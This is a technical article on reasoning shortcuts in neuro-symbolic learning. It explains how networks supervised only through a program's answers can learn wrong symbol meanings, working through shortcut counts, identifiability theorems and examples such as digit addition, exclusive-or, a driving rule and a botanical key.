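On every input that shows $c$, $f$ wrongly outputs $c'$, but the answer is still correct because $\text{program}(c') = \text{program}(c)$. On all other inputs, $f$ and $f^*$ agree, so they lead to the same answer. This means that $f$ answers every possible input correctly and has the same loss as $f^*$. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks using only inputs and correct answers, however many we have.

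Symbols are identifiable when every network that answers perfectly has learned their intended meanings. The argument, which follows a proof in the survey, shows that they are not identifiable here. It assumes the network is flexible enough to represent $f$. It proves only that $f$ exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches it.

In the May 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks, with training data that contained every combination of symbols. One task was to add two handwritten digits. The other was to find the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), where each answer fits four combinations. For each method, they trained networks from different starting points until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly, then counted how many of the 30 had learned a shortcut.

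| Task | How the network reads the input | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | All bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | Each bit separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | Both digits together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Addition | Each digit separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every network in the table gave nearly perfect answers, so these shortcuts are not training failures in the usual sense. The standard version of digit addition is the safe one, because the same small network processes each image separately. Success on it is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the network must process a whole scene at once.

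### Counting the shortcuts

To count shortcuts, one goes through all the remappings the network could learn, keeps those that give the right answer for every combination in the data, and subtracts one for the identity:

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{program}(\alpha(g)) = \text{program}(g) \text{ for all } g \in S\bigr] - 1.$$

Here $A$ is the set of remappings the network can learn, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

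If one digit reader handles all the images in the two earlier sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a remapping assigns one reported digit to each of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other six digits never appear, so their remappings aren't counted. The digits reported for 4 and 5 must add up to 9, and ten pairs do so, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). The digits reported for 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which leaves six pairs. The two sums share no digits, so any pair for one can be combined with any pair for the other. This gives 10 × 6 = 60 remappings that fit, of which 59 are shortcuts.

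Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove all of them. The first forces the network to read 5 as 5. It then has to read 4 as 4 to get 9, and 3 as 3 to get 8. Since 3 + 2 = 5, it also has to read 2 as 2.

The formula becomes simpler if the network can learn any remapping at all and the data contain every combination. Suppose that $n_y$ combinations give the answer $y$. For each of them, the network can report any of the $n_y$, so there are $n_y^{n_y}$ ways to handle that answer. Choices for different answers do not affect each other, which gives

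$$N = \prod_y n_y^{\,n_y} - 1.$$

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Each answer comes from two combinations, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ remappings preserve the correct answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut maps the bits to (0, 0) whenever they are the same and to (0, 1) whenever they differ, which keeps no information about them except the answer.

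A shared reader that handles each bit separately can only report the bits as they are, flip them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two fail because they make every pair look equal. Flipping is the only shortcut. It gets every bit wrong, but the answer is still correct because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ. With three bits, flipping all of them turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, or the reverse, which is why the separately read version of the parity task had no shortcuts.

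For digit addition with all hundred pairs, if the network reads both images together, the same product is about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ remappings. With a shared digit reader, only the identity mapping gets every sum right.

### A driving rule with 823,542 shortcuts

A standard example is a simplified driving rule. The car goes if there is a green light and neither a red light nor a pedestrian; otherwise it stops. Seven of the eight combinations of these three symbols mean stop. The table lists all eight, together with the output of a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light.

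| Symbols in the scene | Correct answer | Symbols the network reports |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | Go | Green light |
| None | Stop | None |
| Red light | Stop | Red light |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Red light |
| Green light, red light | Stop | Green light, red light |
| Green light, pedestrian | Stop | Green light, red light |
| Red light, pedestrian | Stop | Red light |
| All three | Stop | Green light, red light |

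This network has not learned a working concept of a pedestrian, yet the car always takes the correct action. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network with different rules, for instance in an ambulance that may cross red lights.

With an unrestricted network, the go scene has one possible reading and each of the seven stop scenes has seven. So $1^1 \times 7^7 = 823{,}543$ remappings fit, and all but one are shortcuts. In about a third of them (6⁷, or 279,936), the network misreads every stop scene.

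BDD-OIA, the driving dataset behind this example, contains dashcam images with four possible actions and 21 symbols. For its full set of rules, the May 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives a product that comes to roughly 10⁹⁰³. This is an underestimate for an unrestricted network, because it treats the symbols for going ahead, turning left and turning right separately.

These numbers measure how little the answers constrain the symbols. They do not estimate how often training goes wrong, because training does not pick remappings at random. Only seven of the 823,543 remappings report the same combination for every stop scene, so a random choice would almost never produce one. But in the BDD-OIA experiments, the network trained on answers alone reported, for some of the actions, a single combination in place of all the different true ones. The networks that read all the bits together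 in the parity task behaved similarly. As in the leaf task, this is probably the easiest solution to learn, because the network only has to recognise the answer.

### What determines the count

The four adjustable parts of the counting formula are the four causes of reasoning shortcuts given in the May 2023 paper: the program, the combinations in the data, the training objective, and the remappings the network can learn.

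The number of shortcuts depends on which symbol combinations produce the same answer under the program. The survey compares two programs for the same pair of yes-or-no symbols, $C_1$ and $C_2$. If the answer is $2C_1 + C_2$, the four combinations give four different answers and there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three combinations give "yes". An unrestricted network can map each of these three to any of the three and still answer correctly, so $3^3 = 27$ remappings fit, and all but the correct one are shortcuts, which makes 26.

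A program that computes several answers at once usually leaves fewer shortcuts. In the two-sum example, asking for the product of the digits as well as their sum still leaves three. Neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits, so the network can swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, or both. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write in the survey that only the intended reading remains. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second would remove all three shortcuts.

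Each combination in the data adds a condition that a remapping has to meet. In the driving example, if no training image shows a red and a green light together, the network can output anything for the two kinds of scene that contain both, and the number of remappings that fit rises from 823,543 to 1,075,648.

Missing combinations can cause shortcuts even with a shared digit reader. In their first 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues used a task with only four kinds of sum, all of even digits: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. If the network reads a 6 as some digit $t$, it must read 0 as $6-t$, 4 as $10-t$, 8 as $t+2$ and 2 as $8-t$ to get every sum right. These values are all digits from 0 to 9 only when $t$ is from 1 to 6. Six mappings therefore fit the sums, and the five other than the correct one, $t=6$, are shortcuts.

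The May 2023 paper extends this task with four similar sums of odd digits, which also have six solutions. Together that makes 36 remappings that fit. (The paper gives seven solutions for each half and 49 in total, but solving the equations gives six.)

In these experiments, the networks learned the shortcuts almost completely. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 100.

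| Method | F1 for the sums | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

In their best runs, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks labeled all ten digits with only three different values. The equations have exactly two solutions that use only three values, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7. Both solutions mislabel every digit, which is consistent with the near-zero scores.

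The training objective determines which remappings count as perfect. So far it has required only a correct answer, but it can also require a second network to reconstruct the image from the reported symbols and separate information about style, such as the handwriting. This rules out remappings that merge different symbols. In the two-sum example, a network could read both 2 and 5 as 4, but the second network would then have no way to determine which digit to draw. Of the 60 remappings that give correct answers, 36 keep the four digits distinct. One of these is the correct reading, so 35 shortcuts remain.

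For the driving rule, the same requirement reduces $7^7$ to $7! = 5{,}040$, because each of the seven stop scenes needs its own reading. Labeling the symbols is more effective. In the formula from March 2023, each fully labeled stop combination removes one factor of 7. But each additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of combinations that need labels.

The last factor is which remappings the network can learn, and it can outweigh the others. The sums 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 left no shortcuts earlier, but that result depended on using a single reader for all images, so that a 5 had to mean the same on the left as on the right. With separate readers for the left and right images, 48 remappings fit these sums. If the network reads each pair as a whole, 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 remappings fit, because nothing it learns about one pair carries over to the next.

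Digits come in separate images, so it is easy to use the same network to read each one. A street scene is harder to split up. In the driving example, there would be no shortcuts if each symbol could depend only on its own true value and the data contained all eight combinations. But the network that detects red lights receives the whole image, including any pedestrians, and program supervision doesn't train it to ignore them.

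### Ordinary errors and misleading cues

Some wrong symbols are ordinary recognition errors rather than shortcuts. A network that sometimes mistakes a sloppy 3 for an 8 will usually get the sum wrong, so the loss penalizes the mistake, and better training or more examples should reduce it. A shortcut does not increase the training loss in this way. By Marconato and colleagues' definition in the May 2023 paper, a shortcut must fit the training data as well as any network can.

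Real networks rarely reach that standard, which makes the two kinds of error hard to separate in practice. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog trained on answers alone had an F1 score of 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the symbols. Adding symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5, while the action score fell slightly to 68.2. The first network therefore lacked information about the symbols that it did not need for its answers, as one would expect from a shortcut. But 60.5 is still poor, and a lack of symbol labels cannot explain the remaining error. Some of it comes from mistakes in the labels. For many scenes in which the car can turn left, they mark the symbols needed for that conclusion as absent.

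Reasoning shortcuts also differ from the spurious cues that image classifiers often rely on, such as a watermark or a background that happens to go with one class in the training data. Classifiers usually learn these cues from a biased sample, and they give wrong answers once the cue and the class no longer go together. A reasoning shortcut can exist without that bias. In the exclusive-or task, the network sees every possible input, and flipping the bits gives the right answer for all of them.

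The two problems can overlap, since a biased sample also leaves out combinations of symbols, as in the task with even and odd digits. A network can also combine them, as it would in the leaf task if it recognised the species from the background of the photograph and reported the wrong properties. More varied photographs would stop it from relying on the background, but it could still recognise the species in some other way and report the same wrong properties.

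## When correct answers are enough to fix the symbols

In some tasks, a network can get every answer right only by reading the symbols correctly. Digit addition is one such task when the same network reads both digits and the data include all hundred pairs. Several theorems describe when correct answers are enough, but they make different assumptions about the network and the data, so a guarantee for digit addition may not apply to a street scene.

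### From definite readings to hedged ones

The shortcut counts leave out networks that split probability between symbols, for instance by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" half each. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, the May 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues implied that a count of zero rules out these shortcuts too. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any system whose reasoning step meets a condition called extremality.

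Extremality concerns two symbol combinations that lead to different answers. A network that divides its probability between them must be less confident in its most likely answer than it would be using only the combination that gives the more confident answer. In digit addition, (0, 1) gives the answer 1 and (0, 2) gives the answer 2, so a network that puts all its probability on either pair is 100% confident in its answer. If it puts 70% on the first pair and 30% on the second, it is only 70% confident in its most likely answer.

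A network with perfect answers assigns probability 1 to the right answer on every input. Under extremality, every combination of symbols to which it assigns nonzero probability must then lead to that answer. Picking any one of these combinations for each scene therefore produces a definite remapping that also gives right answers. If the identity is the only such remapping, the network must have put all its probability on the true symbols.

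Marconato and colleagues write that extremality holds for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks built from standard fuzzy operators (t-norms and t-conorms). The claim about Logic Tensor Networks seems too broad. Suppose the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian and may otherwise go, and the network splits its probability evenly between an empty road and a scene with both. Each symbol then has a degree of truth of 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "or", a standard choice, adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1, so "stop" comes out completely true even though half the probability is on a combination that means "go". The product "or", which Logic Tensor Networks use by default, gives 0.75.

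The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. For such a network, the count is zero only if each answer in the data can come from just one combination. The driving rule, exclusive-or and digit addition all fail that requirement, so the theorem by itself makes few tasks safe. It is still useful because anyone who brings the count to zero by other means, such as restricting the network, doesn't have to worry separately about hedging.

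### How much an answer rules out

Yang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a program's answers reveal about the symbols. Their knowledge complexity, as Marconato and colleagues present it, is the average number of symbol combinations that an answer rules out:

$$KC = \sum_y p(y)\,\cdot\,\bigl|\{c : \text{program}(c) \neq y\}\bigr|.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of training examples with the answer $y$. In the driving rule with three symbols, "go" fits one of the eight combinations and rules out seven, while "stop" rules out only one. If half the labels are "go", the knowledge complexity is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. It would reach its maximum of 7 only if every answer in the data fit a single combination.

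Whenever the value is below the maximum, an unrestricted network can have zero answer error and an arbitrarily large symbol error. Error here means logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true combination. Take an image with a pedestrian and no lights. A network could give "red light" a probability of 0.99 and "pedestrian" 0.01. Both mean "stop", so the answer loss is zero, while the symbol loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the probability of "pedestrian" falls to one in a million, the symbol loss rises to 13.8, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

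"Unbounded" reflects the logarithm more than the number of mistakes, which is limited. A network with perfect answers must read every "go" scene correctly, because only one combination means "go". If half the scenes are "go", it can misread at most the other half.

Digit addition also falls short of the maximum, with a knowledge complexity of 93.3 out of a possible 99 when all hundred pairs are equally common. The theorem correctly implies that a network reading both images together can learn shortcuts, although a shared digit reader cannot. Knowledge complexity is the same for both networks because it depends only on the program and the mix of answers.

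### One reader for every image

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, obtain a guarantee by restricting the network. They assume that a single classifier labels each of $k$ images separately, and that the images are drawn independently from the same source. They test the program by repeating one symbol $k$ times, computing the answer, and checking that each symbol gives a different answer. Addition passes because two copies of a digit $d$ add up to $2d$, which is different for each digit. Exclusive-or fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0.

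Repeated symbols matter because the guarantee has to hold for any source of images, including one that only ever produces a 1. Under exclusive-or, a classifier that calls all of those images 0 still gets every answer right. If the program passes the test, the symbol error is bounded by a constant times the $k$-th root of the answer error:

$$\text{symbol error} \le C \cdot (\text{answer error})^{1/k}.$$

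For two images, the bound follows from a short calculation. Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that a random image shows symbol $i$ and the classifier reads it as a different symbol $j$. With probability $e_{ij}^2$, both images show $i$ and the classifier reads both as $j$. Because the program passes the test, the answer is then wrong. These events cannot overlap for different choices of $i$ and $j$, so the sum of all the $e_{ij}^2$ is at most the answer error. With $c$ symbols there are $c(c-1)$ possible misreadings, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

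$$\text{symbol error} = \sum_{i \neq j} e_{ij} \le \sqrt{c(c-1)\cdot\text{answer error}}.$$

A follow-up paper, *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024), states the bound in this explicit form. The bound is weak in practice. For ten digits and an answer error of 1%, it guarantees only that the symbol error is at most 95%.

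For sums, Wang and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that the symbol error shrinks in proportion to the answer error, because changing only one digit always changes the sum. If the classifier misreads a share $E$ of the images, it misreads exactly one image of a pair with probability $2E(1-E)$, which makes the sum wrong. An answer error of 1% is possible only if $E$ is below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The weak bound of 95% excludes the second range, so the classifier misreads at most about one digit in 200.

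Multiplication passes the test but does not get this better guarantee, because if one digit is 0, the product stays 0 whatever the classifier predicts for the other.

The proof relies on the digits being drawn independently. The earlier task with the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8 also uses addition and a shared reader, but it has five shortcuts. Its digits come in fixed pairs, and none of them pairs a digit with itself, as the proof requires.

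The test can also be stricter than a particular task requires. Subtraction, for example, fails it because any digit minus itself is 0. But if the data contain every pair of digits from 0 to 9, a shared reader that gets every difference right can misread the digits only by shifting them all by the same amount. Any such shift would push some digit outside the range from 0 to 9, so the reader must read every digit correctly.

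Systems with a different network for each position need a further assumption, that no network is wrong on all its inputs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the left image always shows a 1 and the right image always shows a 7. If the left network outputs 7 and the right network outputs 1, the sum is always right even though both networks are always wrong.

### Training data as a puzzle

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that a repeated symbol is often not a valid input to the program. They look at the whole set of training examples instead. Their network already sorts the images into one group per digit, and the remaining task is to find out which digit each group shows.

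This turns learning into a constraint satisfaction problem, a puzzle like Sudoku in which the unknowns must satisfy a set of rules. Each group is an unknown, and each training example is a rule, such as "groups A and B add up to 8". He and Li prove that program supervision can recover the symbols if and only if the puzzle has exactly one solution.

For tasks with several solutions, He and Li count the symbols on which the solutions disagree. Suppose the answer is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 9. A network can swap 0 and 9 without changing any answer, but it has to read the other eight digits correctly. The solutions therefore disagree on two of the ten symbols, and He and Li bound the average symbol error by 20%. If the sum is divided by 10 instead, the network can add 5 to every digit, reading 0 as 5, 1 as 6 and so on up to 9 as 4. This doesn't change the last digit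 of the sum, which is the answer. The solutions now disagree on all ten symbols, so the bound is 100%.

These bounds are based on counts of symbols, not images, so they hold only if all symbols are equally common. If 0 and 9 made up half the images, a network that swapped them would misread half the images, not a fifth.

The two approaches agree on many small programs but not all. The table assumes one shared reader and data that contain every pair.

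| Program for two images | Repeated symbols give distinct answers | Only the correct reading fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Yes | Yes |
| Product of two digits | Yes | Yes |
| Larger of two digits | Yes | Yes |
| First digit minus second | No | Yes |
| Sum, remainder after division by 9 | No | No |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | No | No |

He and Li also derive how many examples are enough when the solution is unique. For a hundred equally common digit pairs and a target of 1%, their formula gives about 920, roughly enough to see every pair at least once. The number is this small because the grouping is already given.

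The theorem relies heavily on the grouping assumption. In Gao and Jiang's experiments with cats and birds, networks matched every count but mislabelled some photographs, so they had not grouped the animals correctly. He and Li suggest that pretraining on unlabelled images can produce the required groups, but the theorem does not establish whether it does so for a given task.

### Why swapping two symbols is not enough

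A natural way to look for shortcuts is to swap two symbols and check whether the answers are still correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, examines this test for networks that use each symbol for exactly one group of images. If a swap turns one valid reading into another, the answers don't fix the symbols, so they can fix the symbols only if no swap does this.

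A task can pass the swap test and still have shortcuts. Suppose there are three groups of images and the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second group's symbol to be one more than the first's, and the third's to be one more than the second's, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, so the task passes the test. But moving all three symbols one step along gives (1, 2, 0), and another step gives (2, 0, 1). Both satisfy the rules, so the task has two shortcuts.

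Such cases also occur in a standard benchmark. The task with four even and four odd sums has one shortcut that keeps all ten digits distinct. It swaps 0 with 5, 2 with 7, 4 with 9, 6 with 1 and 8 with 3. No single swap preserves all the sums, but making all five together does. With ten symbols there are only 45 single swaps to test, compared with more than 3.6 million possible rearrangements.

Checking every rearrangement quickly becomes impractical. No known method is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one, because Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the correct reading is the only one that satisfies every rule is coNP-complete. One wrong reading that satisfies every rule shows that a task has shortcuts, and anyone can check it quickly, but showing that no such reading exists may require a very long search. The proof converts a standard hard problem, showing that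 a logical formula has no solution, into a question about shortcuts.

Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. The paper's checking procedure encodes the rules in answer set programming, a language for describing search problems to a general-purpose solver. It first confirms that the intended reading satisfies the rules, then excludes that reading and runs the solver to find another. If the solver proves that none exists, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. Otherwise, the solver returns examples of them.

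Takemura and colleagues ran the procedure on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, and stopped counting at 10,000. Several groups of images can share a symbol in the third column but not in the last.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts using each symbol once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
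| Even and odd sums | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (colored shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each search took about half a second or less. The 35 shortcuts for even and odd sums match the earlier count by hand.

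The last four rows are weaker evidence about the real benchmarks. For those tasks, the researchers used between two and eight made-up examples in place of the full training data, and they cut the Kandinsky task from 18 symbols to eight. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would have held for the full data too, but a large count could fall.

### Symmetries between different kinds of symbols

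Takemura and colleagues also analyse shortcuts through symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that turns every valid solution into another valid solution, like the step around the circle in the example with three symbols. Two shortcuts connected by a symmetry are in a sense the same failure with the symbols relabelled. The paper leaves open which general conditions guarantee a single solution.

Xu pointed out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (August 2026) that this definition does not fit the last four tasks in the table, because it applies the same relabelling of one shared set of symbols everywhere. Each of the two objects in a CLE4EVR scene has a color (two possible values), a shape (three), a material (two) and a size (three). A relabelling that swaps two colors has no meaning for a shape.

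The most direct repair is to add dummy values until every attribute has the same number of values. Xu tried this padding on the CLE4EVR rule. Symmetries then failed to connect 90.91% of pairs of solutions, where a solution is a combination of attribute values that satisfies the rule. When Xu gave each attribute of each object its own relabelling, symmetries connected every pair. The padded analysis was also unstable, because changing the order of the attributes in a configuration file changed which values counted as interchangeable.

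Takemura and colleagues did not publish the 90.91% figure, which comes from Xu's attempt to extend their definition. The criticism leaves their three-symbol example and their coNP-completeness result untouched. It does make the last column of the table hard to interpret for the four affected tasks, since "using each symbol once" has no obvious meaning for 21 yes-or-no detectors. (Xu found that one of the 21 driving symbols, "road clear", follows from four of the others, so only 20 are free.)

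For yes-or-no symbols, Xu proves that separate relabellings connect all solutions if and only if the solutions form an affine set. An affine set contains all the combinations that satisfy some list of parity conditions, such as "an odd number of these symbols are present". For example, the two combinations of two symbols with an exclusive-or of 1 form an affine set.

The seven "stop" combinations of the simplified driving rule do not form an affine set, because the size of an affine set is always a power of two. A relabelling that preserves those seven must also leave the single "go" combination in place, and only the relabelling that changes nothing does this. So the many driving shortcuts are not renamings of one another, and we can learn little about them from symmetry. Xu's result explains how alternative solutions relate to each other, but it doesn't supply the missing general condition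 for having only one solution.

Xu also trained networks on digit arithmetic, with ten runs per task, and looked for inputs where the predicted digits were wrong but the answer was right. Xu found 94 in 40,000 evaluations, and the product was zero in all of them. When Xu changed the program so that 7 played the role of 0, all of these errors occurred with 7 instead.

Most of the cases Xu calls shortcuts look like ordinary recognition errors that happened to leave the answer correct. Random, independent misreadings at the networks' own error rates would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed. The networks had not learned a consistent wrong meaning for any digit, which fits with multiplication allowing only one valid reading of the digits.

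### Easy and hard symbols under one program

Multiplication by zero shows that a program without shortcuts can still give much weaker feedback on some symbols than on others. Wang and colleagues (2024) study this imbalance with a program that returns the larger of two digits. This program passes their test because the larger of $d$ and $d$ is $d$, so a model that gets every answer right must also recognize every digit correctly.

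Nearly perfect answers are not enough to fix the symbols. Suppose all hundred pairs are equally common and a shared reader reads every 0 as a 1. The only wrong answer is for (0, 0), so the system is 99% accurate while misreading every zero. If the reader instead reads every 9 as an 8, it gets all 19 pairs that contain a 9 wrong. Training therefore penalizes misreading nines far more than misreading zeros.

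Wang and colleagues compare the symbols by fixing a limit on the overall answer error and computing the largest error each symbol could have within that limit. When all digits are equally common, this largest possible error is highest for 0 and lowest for 9. They also trained a digit classifier with the larger digit of each pair as the label, again with equally common digits, and 0 was indeed the hardest to learn.

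Every digit is equally common here, so the unequal accuracy comes from the program rather than from the rare classes that researchers usually look for. The balance of the data still matters. If all ten answers are equally common instead, (0, 0) must make up a tenth of the pairs, so about 32% of the images show a 0 and only 5% show a 9. Misreading a small share of the zeros then makes about twice as many answers wrong as misreading the same share of the nines, and by Wang and colleagues' bounds, 0 becomes the easiest digit to learn.

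## When the program is wrong, incomplete or learned

The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes that the program derives the right answer from the true symbols. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which introduces rsbench, states this assumption, and Marconato and colleagues write that all theoretical work on the subject relies on it. They call it completeness, because the true symbols must contain everything in the input that bears on the answer. They also write that real tasks can violate it, for instance when the symbols are too coarse to distinguish one answer from another.

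If the assumption fails, the correct reading of the symbols leads to some wrong answers, and training moves the network away from it.

### A key that penalises accurate reading

Suppose a botanical key covers two species. A serrated edge means species A, and a smooth edge means species B. The training set has 1,000 photographs of each. All the leaves of B look smooth, but so do 300 of the leaves of A.

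A network that reports how each edge actually looks gets 70% of the A leaves right. Another network recognizes A by its color and veins and reports "serrated" for every A leaf and "smooth" for every B leaf. It scores 100% on both species, so it has the lower loss.

The gradient formula for digit addition also explains how training leads the network to read smooth-looking leaves as serrated. Only "serrated" leads to species A, so once the answer is known to be A, the updated probability of "serrated" is 1. If the network gave "serrated" a probability of $p$, the push on its logit is $1-p$, which is larger the more confident the network is that the leaf is smooth. For a leaf with obvious teeth, $p$ might be 0.99 and the push only 0.01. For a smooth-looking leaf, an accurate network might have $p = 0.01$, and the push is 0.99.

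This push leads to systematic misreporting only if the photographs contain other cues to the species. Without them, the network could not tell the 300 smooth-looking A leaves from the 1,000 B leaves, and its loss would be lowest if it gave "serrated" a probability of 300/1,300, or 23%, for all of them. The results from Solko-Breslin and colleagues' ordinary network suggest that real leaves offer such cues.

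In the network that scores 100%, "serrated" has come to mean "species A", so the symbol adds no information about the edge once the species is known. The network reports the wrong edge for all 300 smooth-looking A leaves and for no others. Because the reported edge matches the visible edge in the other 1,700 of the 2,000 photographs, a spot check might suggest a decent edge detector with 15% errors.

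The tests for shortcuts would not detect this. Each answer comes from exactly one symbol, so the shortcut count is zero and the knowledge complexity is at its maximum. The count includes only remappings, which depend on the true symbols alone. This network assigns different symbols to two leaves with the same smooth-looking edge because it also uses their color and veins.

### Information that does not belong to the symbol

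Researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which also compute their answers from named symbols but usually learn the final step. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model leaks when its symbols pass on information about the answer that the symbol labels do not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its predictions of whether a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the symbol "young".

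In the leaf example, the two species are equally common, so telling them apart takes one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Knowing the visible edge still leaves about 0.51 bits unresolved on average. A network can get every answer right only if it takes the missing half bit from elsewhere in the photograph and passes it through the symbol "serrated".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that symbol sets in real annotated data are typically incomplete, so useful models have to let the missing information through. That makes sense for a model whose symbol representations have room for extra information. But the fixed program in the leaf example accepts only "serrated" or "smooth", so the missing information can reach it only through a wrong value for the edge. A separate input could instead give the program other evidence about the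 species. The system would be less transparent, but "serrated" could keep its meaning.

### Four causes and their cures

Wrong symbols behind a correct answer can have several causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | Are the answers right if the symbols are read accurately? | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings fit a correct program | A pedestrian reported as a red light | Yes | More information about the symbols, such as labels or a second task |
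| The program ignores the symbol | The size of the blue sphere | Yes | Questions that depend on the symbol |
| The program is wrong or lacks a rule | Benjamin, the great-great-uncle | No | A corrected program, and corrected answers if they are wrong too |
| The input does not show the feature | Fine teeth on a blurred leaf | Not reliably | A better image, or a program that accepts "cannot tell" |

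An ignored symbol is an extreme case of ambiguity, because every value fits. The last two causes can be hard to tell apart, and either could explain the leaf example. The key is wrong about the species if the 300 leaves really are smooth, but if they have fine teeth that the photographs don't show, the key is right and the images are inadequate. Both cases give the same photographs and answers, so training produces the same network. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with concept bottlenecks, where an incomplete symbol set and an unsuitable final layer both lower accuracy and raise leakage scores.

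Symbol labels, the usual cure for ambiguity, do not resolve either problem. Suppose the leaves really are smooth and someone labels them so. For each of these photographs, the answer now requires "serrated" and the label requires "smooth". If the symbol label has weight $\lambda$ relative to the answer, the loss is

$$L = -\log p - \lambda \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With equal weights, the network should give "serrated" a probability of 50%. Getting that down to 10% takes a weight of 9, and the correct species then has a probability of only 10% too. As long as the key is wrong, better symbols mean worse answers.

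If the leaves do have fine teeth, a botanist holding them would label all 1,000 "serrated". The labels and answers then agree, and the network gets both right by recognising the species. Its reports are true, but it infers the teeth from the species without detecting them, so it would probably also mislabel a smooth-edged variety of species A as serrated.

Changing the program also carries risks, since a rule that removes an ambiguity can make the program wrong. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the driving program that red and green lights never occur together. When a green light is present, the network could then no longer report a pedestrian as a red light. But an image of a large junction may show a red light for one lane and a green light for another, and the new rule forbids the accurate reading of such scenes.

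### Letting training choose the rules

If nobody knows the right program, training can help find it. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) adds a choice operator to ordinary logic. The operator takes several candidate rules, and training selects one. If each rule is offered alongside a statement that is always true, training can drop the rule by choosing the statement instead.

Bizzaro and Daniele tested this by having a system predict wildfire risk from 2,048 simulated aerial images, each with seven yes-or-no facts such as whether it was windy. The correct program has three conditions, one of which requires fuel, meaning either forest or a combination of dry vegetation and wind. A perception network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation from the risk labels alone. In one version, the three correct rules were mixed with 12 plausible but wrong ones, and training chose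 among them. Over 20 runs, the systems that started with more correct knowledge performed better on average.

A learned program constrains the symbols less than a fixed one. Suppose a network labels forest as "dry vegetation" and dry vegetation as "forest". The correct fuel rule, "forest, or dry vegetation and wind", then wrongly outputs "no fuel" for a forest without wind. But if training can also choose the rule "dry vegetation, or forest and wind", the two mistakes cancel and every answer is right.

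Bizzaro and Daniele also trained networks on finished games of tic-tac-toe, with a handwritten digit for each X, O and blank, to predict whether X had won. The network's three outputs had no names during training, so the researchers named them afterwards by checking which digits activated each one. The better of their two models found the completely correct formula in four of 30 runs.

### Wrong symbols and wrong rules that cancel out

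Renaming the symbols can repair the vegetation mix-up, because each symbol still stands for one thing and the rule uses it with that meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore do not count such cases as failures. They call a system a joint reasoning shortcut if it answers perfectly on the training data but its symbols and rules differ from the intended ones even after renaming and reordering.

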